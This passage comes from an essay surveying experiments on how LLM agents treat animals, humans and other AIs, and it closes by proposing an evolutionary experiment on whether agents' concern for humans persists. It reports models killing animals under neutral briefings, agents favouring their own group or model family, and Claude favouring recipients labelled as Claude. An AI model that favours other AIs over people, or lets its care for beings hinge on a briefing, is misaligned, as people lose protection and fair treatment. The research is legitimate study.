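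The share of animals the models killed ranged from 0.4 to 98.8 per cent, and more capable models didn't consistently kill fewer. Most of the difference came from the instructions. Five of six reasoning models killed fewer than 6 per cent of the animals when the briefing mentioned morality, but all six killed more than 84 per cent when the briefing was neutral. A short block of operating instructions could also override the moral briefing. Four of the six changed their behaviour when the penalty for swerving changed.

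The models may have treated the neutral version as a puzzle about saving fuel in which the animals were not real. They also killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, perhaps because farmed animals belong to someone. But if a model's choice to spare an animal depends on a sentence in its briefing, whoever writes the briefing largely decides which beings the model spares.

### Do agents favour their own kind?

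Groups of AI agents can form conventions without a leader. Ashery and colleagues had pairs of agents repeatedly pick a name, with a reward if they matched, until the whole group used the same one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the same behaviour would appear if the models were repeating what they had read about such games. Ashery and colleagues answered in their *Reply* (2025) that a committed minority could move a group to a different name, which shouldn't happen if the models were only repeating what they had read. They also found that groups developed a bias towards certain names even when the individual agents had none.

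Their reply is persuasive about names, but a shared name is much simpler than a moral norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) adds that agents can behave alike for different reasons, so matching behaviour doesn't show that they expect anything of one another. For there to be a norm of caring for humans, agents would have to notice when other agents broke it and treat those agents differently.

The most direct test of how AI agents treat humans had an encouraging result. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when everyone was an AI, but not when the experimenters said that the other group was entirely human. Wang and colleagues think the models had learned a rule about treating humans fairly, which would mean that their concern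 for humans was designed or inherited. However, the agents had little to gain by cheating people in a points game.

AI agents seem slightly more willing to believe other AIs. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a majority's answer 13.3 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about the group. The rate rose to 17.4 per cent when the majority were other AIs and the experiment contrasted AIs with humans. Agreeing with someone is different from caring about them. The effect was also much smaller than in a comparable experiment on people, where conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent.

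*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied how five recent models treat other models. In seven settings, an agent could show consideration for another, for example by comforting a distressed colleague or giving up its place in a queue for computing time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38 per cent of the time, and the others 27 to 32 per cent. Claude and Google's Gemini were more considerate towards their own model families, while xAI's Grok treated other Groks worse.

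Claude's choices depended more on how a recipient was labelled than on which model it was. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of trials when the experimenters labelled GPT-5.5 as Claude, but to another Claude labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the even judgement that Anthropic asks for in Claude's constitution. Claude also expressed more concern for larger models than for smaller ones, and it isn't obvious where a human would fall on that scale. None of the recipients was human, so the experiment can't show whether Claude would choose an AI over a person. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which most models sent less money to AIs than to humans.

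Some apparent kindness between AIs is self-interest. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told each model how similar the other player's decisions were to its own. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout.

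The models mostly reasoned that a similar player would make the same choice. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the other player matches your choice with probability *p*, cooperating pays more on average when:

3*p* > *p* + 5(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above about 71 per cent. The argument requires no concern for the other player, and it would give an AI little reason to cooperate with humans, who make decisions differently.

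Group labels may also matter less than experience. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found that the label alone had little effect once choices required a sacrifice. Agents favoured their group mainly after seeing its members favour one another. When they saw their own group favour the other group, all fifteen models favoured the other group too. If humans were the other group, agents might learn to help or neglect them by copying members of their own group.

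### Many generations with costly humans

None of these experiments has the conditions that matter most in the long run, where agents compete to be copied and gain nothing by supporting humans. A better experiment would give several separate populations of agents an economy where they earn resources by working. Each agent could spend some of its income on people who contribute nothing. The agents with the most left over would make more copies of themselves, with small random changes to their values, and the experimenters would record how much each generation gave to humans.

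The experiment would have to run for a long time, because agents that give humans nothing could take thousands of generations to become the majority if their advantage were slight. A short experiment could make concern for humans look stable when it was slowly disappearing.

In some populations, people should choose which agents to copy, to test whether breeding protects humans as Boudry and Friederich expect. In others, agents should be able to refuse to trade with those that neglect humans. In a further group, agents should lose nothing by supporting humans, since concern for humans could fade through random changes alone. If concern disappeared only where agents lost something by supporting humans, selection would be the likely cause.

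The humans should be real people with real money at stake, because models that can recognise AI writing may not believe simulated people are real. The populations should also start from models trained on different text, including some with far fewer stories and arguments about being kind to humans. Otherwise, if every population went on supporting people, the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had found their own reasons or had just kept what they learned from us.
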